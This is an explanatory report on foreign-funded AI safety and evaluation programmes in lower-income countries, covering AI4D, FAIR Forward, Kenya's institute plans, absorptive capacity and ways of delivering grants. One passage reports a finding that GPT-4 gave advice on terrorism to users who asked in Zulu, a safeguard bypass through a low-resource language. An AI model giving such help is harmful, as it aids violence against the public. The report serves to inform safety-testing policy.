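# Externally funded AI safety and evaluation programmes in institutions with little technical capacity

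## What these programmes are, who pays for them and who runs them

Externally funded AI safety and evaluation programmes are projects in which a government, a foundation or an AI company pays an institution, usually in a lower-income country, to test AI systems or to train people who can. AI evaluation means testing a model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and how safe it is. The host institution, the local body that does the work, is a university laboratory, a regulator, a government safety institute or a non-profit. The funding covers salaries, training, computing power, paid access to commercial AI models, data collection and workshops.

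Most funders also want capacity building, meaning support that leaves people and institutions able to do work they could not do before. Its success depends partly on the host's absorptive capacity, the amount of outside money and work an institution can use well in a given time. A laboratory with two engineers and a part-time accountant might test a chatbot competently on a small grant but fail on one ten times the size, because the same few people would have to hire, buy, report and do the science at once.

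### Three activities called evaluation

Funders and researchers use the word "evaluation" for three activities that need different staff.

Evaluators mostly test a model's safety by sending it a large set of prompts and scoring the answers. They use either a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, or red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, measures seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, for 30 models across 42 scenarios. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that one full run took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models.

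An audit of a deployed system examines a system already in use, including its data and its effects on the people it scores. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit that their organisation, Eticas, made of a Latin American government's model for finding children at risk. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking quality (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the model predicts separation of a child from the family, which happens to only about 3 children in 1,000, so most of that score comes from correctly ranking the many children who were never in danger. The system triggers an alert for the top 5 per cent of scores, and at that threshold it caught 73 per cent of the cases. Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, and the system would flag 5,000, including about 219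 of the 300. The other 81 would get no alert, and about 4,780 of the flagged children would be false alarms, which a caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 score would not guess.

Trials of usefulness test whether people who have an AI tool do better than people who don't. Evaluators give the tool to some clinics, schools or farmers and not to others, ideally at random, and compare the results. A tool can pass a safety test and an audit without helping anyone. These trials need survey teams and statisticians but very few GPUs.

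Much confusion about how much money goes to "AI evaluation" in poorer countries comes from adding these activities together.

### The main programmes

Artificial Intelligence for Development, or AI4D, is the best documented of them. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, and the Swedish aid agency SIDA launched it for Africa in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars, according to AI4D's own timeline. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) joined through a partnership announced at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The second phase, which covers Asia as well, runs from April 2024 to March 2029. Its value is £63.6 million, of which Britain pays £53 million, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the ministry's annual review of the programme. (The public announcements, £38 million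 in 2023 and £20 million in 2024, add up to only £58 million, so the review's total is the better one to quote.)

By April 2025 AI4D had 12 laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries, including two in Senegal. Canada is the only funder of the labs in Mali and Burkina Faso. Three policy hubs, in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, advise governments in their regions, and three innovation networks work on food security, health and gender. In October 2025 the British and Canadian funders added an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town. The UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* calls it the 12th lab and the second in South Africa, but FCDO had already counted 12 labs in April, so the network has either 12 or 13.

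FCDO sorts the programme's work into six outputs: two on policy and governance, and one each on data, skills, innovation and scaling up tools that work. None of them is for testing AI models, so the £63.6 million should not be counted as funding for AI safety testing. The Cape Town hub comes closest, since its plans include tools that detect AI risks in several African languages.

Funders also tend to support hosts that already have funding. The Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana holds two AI4D grants, one of them to coordinate all the other labs, as well as €1.03 million from the French embassy and separate money from FCDO's office in Ghana. It has also done projects with Google. This support is a sign of the lab's quality, but it also means that several funders are relying on the same group of people.

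Germany's counterpart is FAIR Forward, which the development ministry (BMZ) funds and GIZ, the government's development agency, runs. It covers 2019 to 2026 and has seven partner countries: Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda, South Africa, India and Indonesia. BMZ Digital.Global's *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation* credits it with 91 open datasets, more than 50 open AI models and "capacity building for over 256,400 professionals". The last figure measures how many people the programme reached, not how many could test a model afterwards. FAIR Forward's most useful product for evaluation is probably a set of thirteen assessments that Eticas carried out with its support between 2022 and 2026, on systems such as a landslide warning model in Rwanda and a coffee-yield estimator in Uganda, along with an open guide to the method.

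The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact is much smaller and pays for trials that test whether AI is useful. The British government launched it in October 2025 with £2.75 million, £1 million of it from FCDO, as part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. J-PAL and IDinsight, two organisations known for field trials of aid projects, run it. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* gives the total as more than 5 million Canadian dollars, which is about the same as £2.75 million, and lists the funders as IDRC, FCDO, Google.org and the philanthropy Community Jameel. The alliance grew out of a standing group of AI aid funders that also includes the Gates Foundation and BMZ. The American aid agency USAID belonged to the group until the US government restructured the agency.

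The network of AI safety institutes, by contrast, is a forum in which governments compare methods. An AI safety institute is a body that a government sets up or mandates to test advanced AI and study its risks. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven, but *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the same ten. It describes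 a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. Kenya is the only African member.

Companies and UN agencies became more visible in 2026. In September Kenya signed a joint declaration with the American AI company Anthropic, which *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*, from the state broadcaster KBC, describes as a framework for skills, research, public services, and AI safety and evaluation. Neither that report nor Whitehead's (2026) *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* mentions a sum of money, an allotment of computing power or a timetable, so for now it is a promise to cooperate. At the Nairobi AI Forum, Italy's ambassador spoke of aid in the form of 1.5 million GPU hours, shared out with the Italian supercomputing consortium Cineca, plus credits from Amazon and Microsoft, according to UNDP's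 *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*. By the HELM figures above, the GPU hours would cover the open-model part of about 77 full runs if the recipients used them for evaluation, though most will surely use them for other work.

### Why funders call the hosts low-capacity

Dias puts the first allocations for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The 2025 budgets of richer members' institutes are much larger, at $82 million in the United States, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the European Union and $36.5 million in Canada. (Galdon Clavell and Magaard give $10 million and a few dozen staff as the average for the new safety institutes, which is hard to reconcile with those four figures.) India and Brazil are large economies with strong universities, and most host countries have less to spend. In Kenya, most AI research funding comes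 from foreign grants and multinational companies (International Science Council, 2026).

Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Dias cites an estimate that about 75 per cent of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models. Institutions elsewhere can rent capacity over the internet, but price remains a barrier. Google charges from around $500 a month for its weakest GPUs to $64,000 for its strongest. A year at the top rate would cost $768,000, more than a third of India's whole allocation.

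Figures on staff are scarcer. A British government study found 524 firms and more than 12,500 people in the country's AI assurance industry, which checks whether AI systems are trustworthy. By contrast, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years, and no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa. Dias interviewed twenty practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, who said that training was expensive, courses were few and skilled people kept leaving for better pay abroad.

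Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that low capacity is a result of too little paid demand for evaluation, not the cause. Nobody with power over deployed AI systems in these countries is required to have them checked, and no large funder makes independent evaluation a condition of its money. Their evidence is the thirteen FAIR Forward assessments, which found fixable problems in every system with modest resources and local teams that willingly opened their code and data.

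The argument has merit, but the evidence for it is limited because Eticas did the assessments itself. The thirteen cases show that developers in Uganda or Rwanda can go through an evaluation, but not whether an institution there could carry one out alone. Eticas would also benefit if funders adopted its advice. Demand for audits and local skill probably have to grow together, since a funder that required audits tomorrow would mostly be hiring foreign auditors for some years.

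### Kenya's safety institute

Kenya is the only African member of the network founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but on the official record it has no such institute. Its delegate at the network's San Francisco launch was Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030* (2025) lists an institute as a plan, with item 5.2.3 of its governance table reading "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The entry gives no headcount or budget, and its indicator counts safety policies and regulations adopted, so the government could meet its target without opening an institute. CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, a summary of the strategy by legal researchers at Strathmore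 University in Nairobi, says Kenya will "potentially develop" one.

In June 2026 Kenya's Cabinet created a standing committee to steer AI policy, described in CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would set up an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, with its own staff and legal personality. Neither body is a testing laboratory, though either might one day house technical testers.

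Even Kenya's national AI policy depends on outside money. The ICT ministry leads the process, a Kenyan policy network called KICTANet does most of the implementing, and the British High Commission provides money and expertise, according to *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy*. The committee planned to finish by June 2026, but in September an official explained in The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that the draft was still being validated and public participation had not started. A funder who plans to support "Kenya's AI safety institute" should therefore expect to pay for its creation and ask which ministry will employ the staff.

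### Which harms count as safety

People disagree about what these programmes are for. Some want host institutions to study the risks of the most advanced models, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Others want them to examine the AI systems that already make decisions about local people.

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, argue for attention to advanced AI risks, which they say cross borders and will do the most damage where defences are weakest. Companies also build their safeguards mainly in English. The paper cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism to users who asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is now an old model and this flaw may well have been fixed, but its cause, limited safety training in languages with little data, applies to any model whose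 makers test mainly in English. They also argue that governments share what they know about dangerous capabilities in forums such as the institute network, and that a country without people who can follow the discussion will miss this information. They want a regional task force because few African states could staff a team alone.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the strongest case for the other side. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, many in welfare, health and policing, and almost nobody has evaluated them. The new safety institutes have no mandate to do so, because their founders set them up to test frontier models. This gap matters less in richer countries, where regulators, courts and journalists cover some of it. In most poorer countries, they argue, there is no other scrutiny. They overstate the institutes' narrowness a little, since Singapore's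 has written on how to test whole systems as well as models, but publishing a method does not give an institute the right to inspect a welfare database.

African researchers have mostly argued for a broad definition. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, treat safety as both a social and a technical matter, and include election deepfakes, job losses and environmental harm. They found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the states measured, and they too want an African AI safety institute. Several of them work for organisations that AI4D supports, and one works for IDRC, so their definition and the programme's priorities have developed together. Kenya's government has lately stressed the more specific aim of protecting children, as Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported in September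 2026.

A host with money for access and computing can often start testing a commercial model within weeks. Auditing a welfare system requires the owner's permission, which a grant cannot buy. Even Amnesty International, a large organisation, was refused access when it tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about its residents, and had to publish its method instead. Eticas finished its child-welfare audit in 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released the report.

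Deployed systems still seem the better place to start for a host with a handful of staff, mainly because ten members of a well-funded network are already working on frontier models and almost nobody is working on deployed systems. The clear exception is testing the safety of frontier models in local languages, because a small team in Nairobi or Kumasi has language skills that the institutes in London and Washington would struggle to hire.

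## Working out how much a host institution can absorb

A funder that knows what it wants a host to test still has to decide how much money to offer and how quickly. Too little money leaves the host spending its time on applications and reports, while too much leaves posts empty, servers in their boxes and nobody senior with time to check the test results. Researchers who study absorptive capacity try to find the level in between. Their work developed in management studies and the economics of aid, and was not designed for AI laboratories.

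### Two literatures

In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They were trying to explain why some firms profit from outside research and others don't. *Absorptive Capacity* (Abou Serie, Ayiro and colleagues, 2009), a background paper for a UNESCO report on education, summarises their argument and applies it to aid. What a firm can learn depends on what it already knows, including basic skills, a vocabulary it shares with the outsiders and some familiarity with recent work in the field. Cohen and Levinthal found that firms decide how much to spend on research partly according to the conditions for learning in their industry. A firm's research spending therefore also gives it the ability to understand other people's research.

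If what an institution can learn depends on what its staff already know, the same workshop on red teaming will teach a lot to a lab whose staff already send prompts to commercial models through code, and very little to a lab where nobody has done so. Zahra and George (2002) separated the capacity to acquire and understand knowledge from the capacity to use it. Abou Serie and colleagues describe a similar gap in government, where officials may be good at discussing policy and running pilots but unable to run a programme at scale. A funder should likewise treat a good grant proposal as evidence that the host understands the problem, but not that it can run the programme.

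Aid economists asked a different question, which is when another dollar of aid stops helping. Clemens and Radelet (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, took it up because the United States was about to launch the Millennium Challenge Account, a fund meant to give $5 billion a year to some 20 to 25 poor countries. They collected studies that relate a country's aid, as a percentage of its GDP, to its economic growth. Most of these studies fit a curve of this form:

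growth = *a* × aid − *b* × aid² + other influences

The squared term makes each extra dollar add less than the one before. Extra aid adds nothing once aid reaches *a* divided by 2*b*, which Clemens and Radelet call the saturation point. In one study of 31 African countries, *a* was 0.098 and *b* was 0.002, so the saturation point was 24.5 per cent of GDP. In most of the studies, it was between 15 and 45 per cent. Better institutions seem to raise it. In one model, the saturation point was about 19 per cent for a country that scored 2 on the World Bank's six-point scale for policies and institutions, and about 43 per cent for a country that scored 4.5.

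A sensible funder would stop adding money well before saturation. Clemens and Radelet define a country's absorptive capacity as the point at which the return on additional aid falls to the lowest level the donor will accept, and suggest setting that level at the return the money could achieve elsewhere.

The percentages are not very reliable. Clemens and Radelet chose studies that had found a positive effect and had tested for diminishing returns, and they acknowledge that other studies find no link between aid and growth. They call their range broadly indicative at best and warn against applying it to any particular country. Researchers also disagree about whether aid's effect on growth depends on economic policy. Abou Serie and colleagues recount that Burnside and Dollar (1997) found that aid raised growth only in countries with good economic policies, that Easterly and colleagues later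 added new data and doubted that it helped much even there, and that Hansen and Tarp (2000) found that it helped under bad policies too.

A funder can't use a share of GDP to judge how much a university lab can handle. The useful parts of the research on aid are the marginal question (what would the next £100,000 do here, and what would it do at another host?) and the explanation of why returns fall. Clemens and Radelet give four causes. Large inflows can push up the exchange rate and weaken tax collection, which hardly matters for a lab grant. Aid can also damage institutions, for example by drawing talented staff away from them. The other two, shortages of some essential resource and the donors' own procedures, cause most of the problems in a small AI programme.

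### Which resource runs out first

Clemens and Radelet use the example of a programme that delivers medicines. If there are too few warehouses to store the drugs or too few doctors to see the patients, paying for more drugs achieves nothing. In a small AI lab, the shortage is usually in senior supervision, finance and procurement, legal and ethical approvals, access to data, computing power, or the leaders' attention. The lab can take on only as much work as the scarcest of these allows.

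Supervision is the easiest limit to calculate. In an illustrative case, a lab has three senior researchers who can each spend 8 hours a week supervising junior staff, and each new junior needs 6 hours a week. The lab has 24 hours in total, enough for 4 juniors. If a grant pays for 10 and the lab hires them all, each gets 2.4 hours, 40% of what they need. An outside mentor who gives 12 hours a week raises the limit to 6 juniors. To supervise all 10, the lab would need 36 hours of outside help, more than its own staff provide, and the outsiders would in effect be running the training.

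Now suppose the lab's one finance officer can process 60 purchases and contracts a year, and each junior's work generates 12. Finance then limits the lab to 5 juniors. Those five need 30 hours of supervision, so half of the mentor's time goes unused. The funder would have done better to pay for a part-time bookkeeper as well.

The 8-hour figure is open to question, because a professor who teaches two courses and advises a ministry may have 3 hours a week to spare. Three such professors can together supervise one new junior properly. A funder can check how much time the seniors have before making the award by asking for their teaching timetables and a list of their other grants.

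The senior education officials who wrote with Abou Serie named poor knowledge of donors' procurement procedures, the rules for buying goods and services with public or donor money, as the most common cause of delay in older aid programmes. In one bilateral programme that combined health and education, most of the money went unspent year after year because very few people in the education ministry understood the documentation. The officials thought this gap was easy to close. Some reported that short, specific training in the donors' procedures had raised the amount their ministries could absorb by as much as 100 per cent in two to three years. These are the officials' own estimates for school systems, but an AI lab that has to buy cloud computing from a foreign company under a donor's rules has the same problem.

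AI projects themselves provide evidence on approvals and data. *Lessons Learned*, from the German programme FAIR Forward, reports that good data collection under the Lacuna Fund, a large scheme that pays for open training data, took 1.5 to 2.5 years on average. Grant holders had underestimated how many approvals and legal agreements they would need, including agreements with data collectors and the organisations that held the data. They also underestimated the distances involved and the time it took to win over the people whose acceptance they needed. Contracts with third parties ran late, staff left, and droughts, heat and heavy rain interrupted fieldwork. Some existing data turned out to be unusable. Many teams considered how others would find and maintain the dataset only towards the end, when little of the budget was left.

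Testing a chatbot in a local language takes a much smaller dataset than training one, so an evaluation team should be able to move faster. The team still needs a lawyer's view on who owns the text, and ethical clearance if it records or interviews people. FAIR Forward advises grant holders to allow plenty of time for ethical approvals, include legal expertise on the project team and run a pilot before collecting the full dataset.

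Government data can take even longer to arrive, or never arrive. In several FAIR Forward projects with public bodies, access depended on another authority, and in some the data never arrived because the partners were wrong about what kind of data they held. Support from senior officials eventually helped. FAIR Forward advises securing the data before the project starts. For an audit of a welfare or policing system, that means having a signed agreement and a sample file before hiring anyone.

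Computing power is often not the scarcest resource for evaluation, though it gets the most publicity. A server with eight GPUs provides about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, and a full run of the HELM test suite takes about 19,500. A lab that ran the whole suite once a year would therefore leave the server idle nearly three-quarters of the time. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists underuse, high initial cost and complex maintenance among the risks of buying hardware. It argues that computing power is useful only alongside good data and people who know how to work with it. IDRC seems to agree, since its project to widen African access to computing also aims to teach people to use the equipment.

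Leaders' attention is the hardest to measure. Clemens and Radelet write that some governments received hundreds of visits from donors in a year, sometimes more than a thousand, and that the most talented officials bore most of the load. Successful AI labs are developing the same problem on a smaller scale. FCDO reports that governments now call on AI4D's labs for policy advice. The programme supported 27 events in its first year against a target of 10, which FCDO scores as substantially exceeding expectations. The score doesn't account for the time each event took from people who could have been supervising students.

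Each shortage usually shows within the first few months of a grant. But the same signs can have causes on the funder's side, so the table gives something to check for each one before blaming the host.

| Resource | Early sign | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Juniors wait a week or more for comments; errors turn up only in final reports | Whether the grant pays for senior staff time |
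| Finance and procurement | Underspending, mostly on purchases; late financial reports | When the funder's money and approvals arrived |
| Legal and ethical approvals | No application submitted by the third month | Whether the funder requires a second review of its own |
| Data access | A supportive partner but no signed agreement or sample file | Whether anyone has confirmed that the data exist |
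| Computing power | Unopened equipment; cloud credits close to expiry | Whether the lab asked for the equipment |
| Leaders' attention | Late hiring, because job adverts wait for one person's signature | How many other funders rely on that person |

### AI4D's warning about its own hosts

FCDO, one of AI4D's funders, lists limited absorptive capacity in African institutions as a risk in its 2025 review. It notes that AI4D's partner funders are coordinating their investment in computing and African languages while governments and companies are also spending more. It considers a large influx of money more likely now, and warns that this "still risks overwhelming the relatively small number of institutions". It also notes a spike in governments' interest in AI4D.

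The entry updates a risk that FCDO had already recorded and adds one remedy to the earlier list. IDRC is exploring whether to bring in intermediaries, organisations with more capacity that could receive the money, while it helps African institutions strengthen their financial management. The funders also plan to keep aligning their priorities to avoid duplication. FCDO calls the change minor and leaves the programme's overall risk rating at moderate.

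The programme showed little sign of overload in its first year. Its grantees met or exceeded every target FCDO had set, and it supported 19 graduate students instead of the planned 10. But the first year hardly tested the labs' capacity, because there were fewer than two students for each of the 12 labs, and two of those labs, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, were still "soon to be established". The programme also took longer than expected to find an approach and a partner for its work on education, climate change and disability, a delay that arose in the funders' own planning.

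Spending also started slowly. By April 2025 FCDO had paid out about £6.5 million of its £53 million, or 12 per cent, with four of the five years left. To spend the rest on time it must average about £11.6 million a year, nearly twice the first-year rate. A slow first year is normal, and some of the growth will go to Asia, but much of the remaining growth will have to pass through the institutions FCDO worries about.

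FCDO's own measures of success could make this worse, because one of them is the amount of extra funding that AI4D-supported innovations attract. FCDO counted the French embassy's grant to the Responsible AI Lab in Ghana as evidence of value for money. The grant may well be that, but it also gave more work to a lab that already had several funders, and no indicator in the review measures a lab's spare capacity. An easy improvement would be to report how many active grants each host has and how many senior staff run them.

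The influx is also less certain than it was. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) reports that Britain has cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56 per cent from its 2024/25 level. A lab that hired in expectation of growth could instead see its income drop after a short boom. In September 2026 Vota still gave the A+ review as the latest one published, which matches the score from April 2025. There are therefore no public second-year figures to show whether spending has caught up.

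### Starting small or funding at full size

AI4D started small. In 2021 it invited public universities to apply for two lab grants of 1 million Canadian dollars each over three years, one for an English-speaking region and one for a French-speaking region. IDRC counts three labs in that first phase. AI4D expanded to 12 labs only after an outside firm had evaluated the first phase, and 15 of the 34 projects in the new portfolio came from the old one.

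Velasco and colleagues propose a similar sequence for financing AI in poorer countries. A country first writes an investment case, which independent experts review. If it passes, the country receives a first round of money, usually for 12 months, to begin the work and record the starting conditions. Later rounds depend on results. They based the proposal on a comparison of nine international funds, including Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Green Climate Fund. They acknowledge that no published research has tested which order of AI investments works best in low-income countries, so the case for funding in stages rests on analogy with other kinds of aid.

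The older evidence points the same way. According to Abou Serie and colleagues, De Renzio (2005) found that returns fall sooner when aid grows quickly, as well as when it is large, because rapid growth strains a weak system. In *The Millennium Challenge Account*, Clemens and Radelet (2005) found that countries that used aid well from the 1970s had needed stable, moderately large support for decades, and they thought a short burst of heavy funding was unlikely to work.

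The supervision example shows why starting small and growing can work better than hiring many people at once. Suppose the lab hires 4 juniors instead of 10, and after 18 months two of them are skilled enough to need only 2 hours of supervision a week and to give 3 hours each to newcomers. The lab can now provide 30 hours of supervision a week. The two experienced juniors use 4 of those hours and the other two still need 12, which leaves 14, enough for 2 newcomers at 6 hours each. The lab can therefore grow to 6 juniors without an outside mentor. A lab that hired 10 people at the start might have no juniors who could supervise by then, because none of them got enough help to learn. The comparison assumes that the trained juniors stay, and keeping them is often the hardest part.

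Starting small has drawbacks too. A £50,000 grant can bring nearly as many forms and audits as a £500,000 one, so a host with several small grants may spend most of its scarce administrative time on paperwork. Few good engineers leave a secure job for a 12-month contract, and if the second round of funding arrives late, the host has to let people go and then hire again.

The Lacuna figures raise another problem, which Velasco and colleagues don't discuss. If good data collection takes 18 to 30 months, a project that is going well may have no dataset to show after a year. A funder that releases money based on results at month 12 will therefore favour work that avoids new data, such as translating an existing English test, which is a poor choice for local-language safety testing. The first review could instead check whether the approvals have come through, the data agreement is signed and the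 pilot worked.

Even a small programme shouldn't be short. FAIR Forward found that one-off hackathons, where teams build something with AI in a few days, rarely led to anything lasting, even when the organisers had spent a lot of time preparing the research question. One large African institution asked for a hackathon but then chose a one-year challenge. FAIR Forward now recommends longer formats with fellowships for a few promising teams.

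The best arrangement is probably to commit funding for the full period, say five years, with a small first-year budget that grows as particular shortages ease. The first year's money would go mainly to whatever is scarcest. Clemens and Radelet give the example of a truck shortage that holds up fertiliser deliveries, where the aid should buy trucks. For a lab, this might mean paying the university to release a professor from teaching, or hiring a procurement officer before the second engineer. The funder would raise the budget when the lab could show that supervision or purchasing had caught up, which is a better guide than the number of papers or events.

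Full funding from the start makes sense in fewer cases, where the host already has experienced supervisors, a finance office that knows the funder's rules, and the data it needs. An established lab that has lost another donor may be in this position, and a cautious first phase would only break up a team that already works.

### Whose delay is it?

Some people distrust the whole concept because calling a host "low-absorption" can be a polite way to refuse it money, or a reason for the funder to keep control, when the delays may come from the funder's own rules. Abou Serie and colleagues acknowledge that the idea can appear to "blame the victim" and set out to test that objection.

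Luis Crouch, an economist at the American research organisation RTI, asked a group of serving and former senior education officials from Egypt, Guinea-Bissau, Honduras and Kenya to respond from experience to a provocative hypothesis, that donors create or greatly worsen many absorption problems. They partly rejected it. One estimated that about 70 per cent of apparent problems were real, whoever had caused them, and that the other 30 per cent existed only in donors' perceptions. Another thought that about half came from a real lack of capacity in the country and half from inflexible donors. These figures can't be combined because the two officials were dividing up different things, and both are impressions from a tiny sample. But officials from countries that receive aid had reason to blame the donors, so it is telling that they accepted a good share of the blame themselves.

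They also described how donors cause delays. Procedures were vague or contradictory, and the donor's local staff often couldn't answer basic questions about them, so they referred these to headquarters, where a reply could take a long time. Joint funding didn't necessarily help, because it could be unclear which donor had the power to decide.

According to FCDO's review, AI4D projects could need financial approval from both FCDO and IDRC, which FCDO calls a "double burden". Someone who saw only the spending figures would have mistaken a lab waiting for its second approval for one that could not spend its funding. For the expansion into Asia, the two funders changed the budget so that each pays in full for separate items, and projects no longer need both approvals.

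In his 2007 *Testimony Before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs*, Radelet rejected the charge that the Millennium Challenge Account could not spend the money Congress had given it, but agreed that it had moved too slowly. *The Absorptive Capacity Limit*, from ESID, a research centre at the University of Manchester, makes the general point that absorptive capacity can rise, either because the recipient manages money better or because the donor makes its aid easier to handle.

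Reputation is a further obstacle. Abou Serie and colleagues describe how donors that have had a bad experience with a ministry stay away, so they never learn whether it has improved, and their staff pass on the bad news to other donors. Some officials had fixed their procurement problems but found that donors were slow to try them again. Ministries with good reputations attracted project after project until they too became overloaded. AI funders could similarly overload the handful of labs they already know. The paper recommends that donors sometimes try an institution that others have written off, and a small first grant is a cheap way to do it.

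The objection is therefore partly right, and a funder can settle it case by case by keeping a record of dates. If a lab orders cloud computing in January and receives it in September, the record should show how long the request spent with the lab, the university's purchasing office and the funder. If the funder held it for five of those eight months, the lab's underspending would be very weak evidence about its capacity.

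The record matters even more for decisions about control. The officials thought their ministries mostly lacked knowledge of donors' procedures, and that general knowledge of education and public management was less of a problem. The same may be true of a lab in Kumasi or Kampala, which could be slow with a purchase order and still know better than its funder which harms a chatbot is likely to cause in Twi or Luganda. If the lab's bookkeeping is weak, the funder has good reason to release money in stages or pay for an accountant, but not to choose the tests itself.

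## Choosing how support is delivered

A lab that understands local harms but takes eight months to buy cloud computing needs a bookkeeper more than a visiting scientist. The funder could pay for a bookkeeper, do the purchasing itself, or set up its own team alongside the lab and let the lab's staff observe. Any of these might produce the same test results, but people mostly learn the tasks they do themselves, so whoever holds the money and signs the contracts usually ends the project knowing how to run the next one.

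### Direct grants

In a direct grant, the host receives the money, hires the staff, buys the equipment and reports to the funder. AI4D supports its university labs this way, with grants that are small for AI work. Makerere University in Uganda has 1 million Canadian dollars for 48 months, according to IDRC's *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab*, and AI4D lists 1.008 million for the University of Dodoma in Tanzania. IDRC's *Responsible artificial intelligence lab* puts the first grant to the lab in Ghana at 550,800 dollars over 32 months. Makerere's 250,000 dollars a year would rent Google's strongest GPUs for less than three months, but it goes much further on students and small experiments.

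Public universities are sensible hosts for this kind of grant because they already employ the professors, admit new students every year, and can make a new course part of a degree. A weak finance office needn't rule a university out, because IDRC checks each host before signing and adjusts the payment schedule to the risk.

Apart from slow spending, the usual problem with grant agreements is that they fix the plan too early. FAIR Forward found that they can affect how innovation proceeds, and advises building in flexibility and adding other kinds of contract where the work needs several rounds. Testing AI models takes several rounds, and a model named in a January proposal may have been replaced by September. The agreement should therefore fix the languages, the harms and the number of test rounds, but leave the choice of models open.

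A direct grant suits a host that has both a senior researcher with free time and a finance office that has dealt with a foreign funder before, but most hosts have only one of these.

### Intermediaries and hubs

FCDO funds the AI4D labs through an intermediary, IDRC, which chooses the hosts, checks their budgets and monitors each grant. In the programme's first year, FCDO attributed 86 per cent of its budget to research and dissemination, 4.9 per cent to staff and travel for running the programme and 9.1 per cent to indirect costs. About £14 in every £100 therefore paid for IDRC's work, which seems a fair price for supervising 34 projects.

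An intermediary can also do some of the host's work for it, such as buying cloud credits. This may save the host months, but its bookkeeper learns nothing about the funder's rules, and the next order will be just as hard. It is better if the intermediary places the first order with the bookkeeper watching, and the bookkeeper places the second. Reports to the original funder should also name the host. Otherwise the host can do good work for five years and still lack the record to win a direct grant.

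Four of AI4D's health networks add another layer, because each has a hub that receives a grant and gives smaller ones to projects in its region. One, on epidemics, supports a team at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana that trained a model on 25,344 wingbeat recordings to tell mosquito species apart, with a success rate of 92 per cent. If a hub also kept £14 of each £100 it received, about £74 of FCDO's original £100 would reach the projects. A third layer keeping the same share would reduce that to about £64. FCDO's review gives no figure for what the hubs keep.

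The hub learns how to be a funder, which the small projects don't. The Latin American hub for reproductive and maternal health put together a team of specialists in gender, ethics and medicine, who guided applicants through their proposals. The projects get a small budget to practise on and a funder that speaks their language.

Sub-grants also tend to produce many small, similar products. The first phase of AI4D's African network on reproductive and maternal health led mostly to chatbots for different groups of users, such as one from the University of Embu in Kenya that talks to young people about HIV in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang. About 500 students used it. In the second phase the network plans to build one general assistant that other countries can adapt. Starting with many small projects might be a reasonable way to find out what works before spending more, but an evaluation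 programme would find it harder to merge its results. If ten sub-grants each test chatbots in a different language, nobody will be able to compare the scores unless the hub agrees a common format with the teams beforehand.

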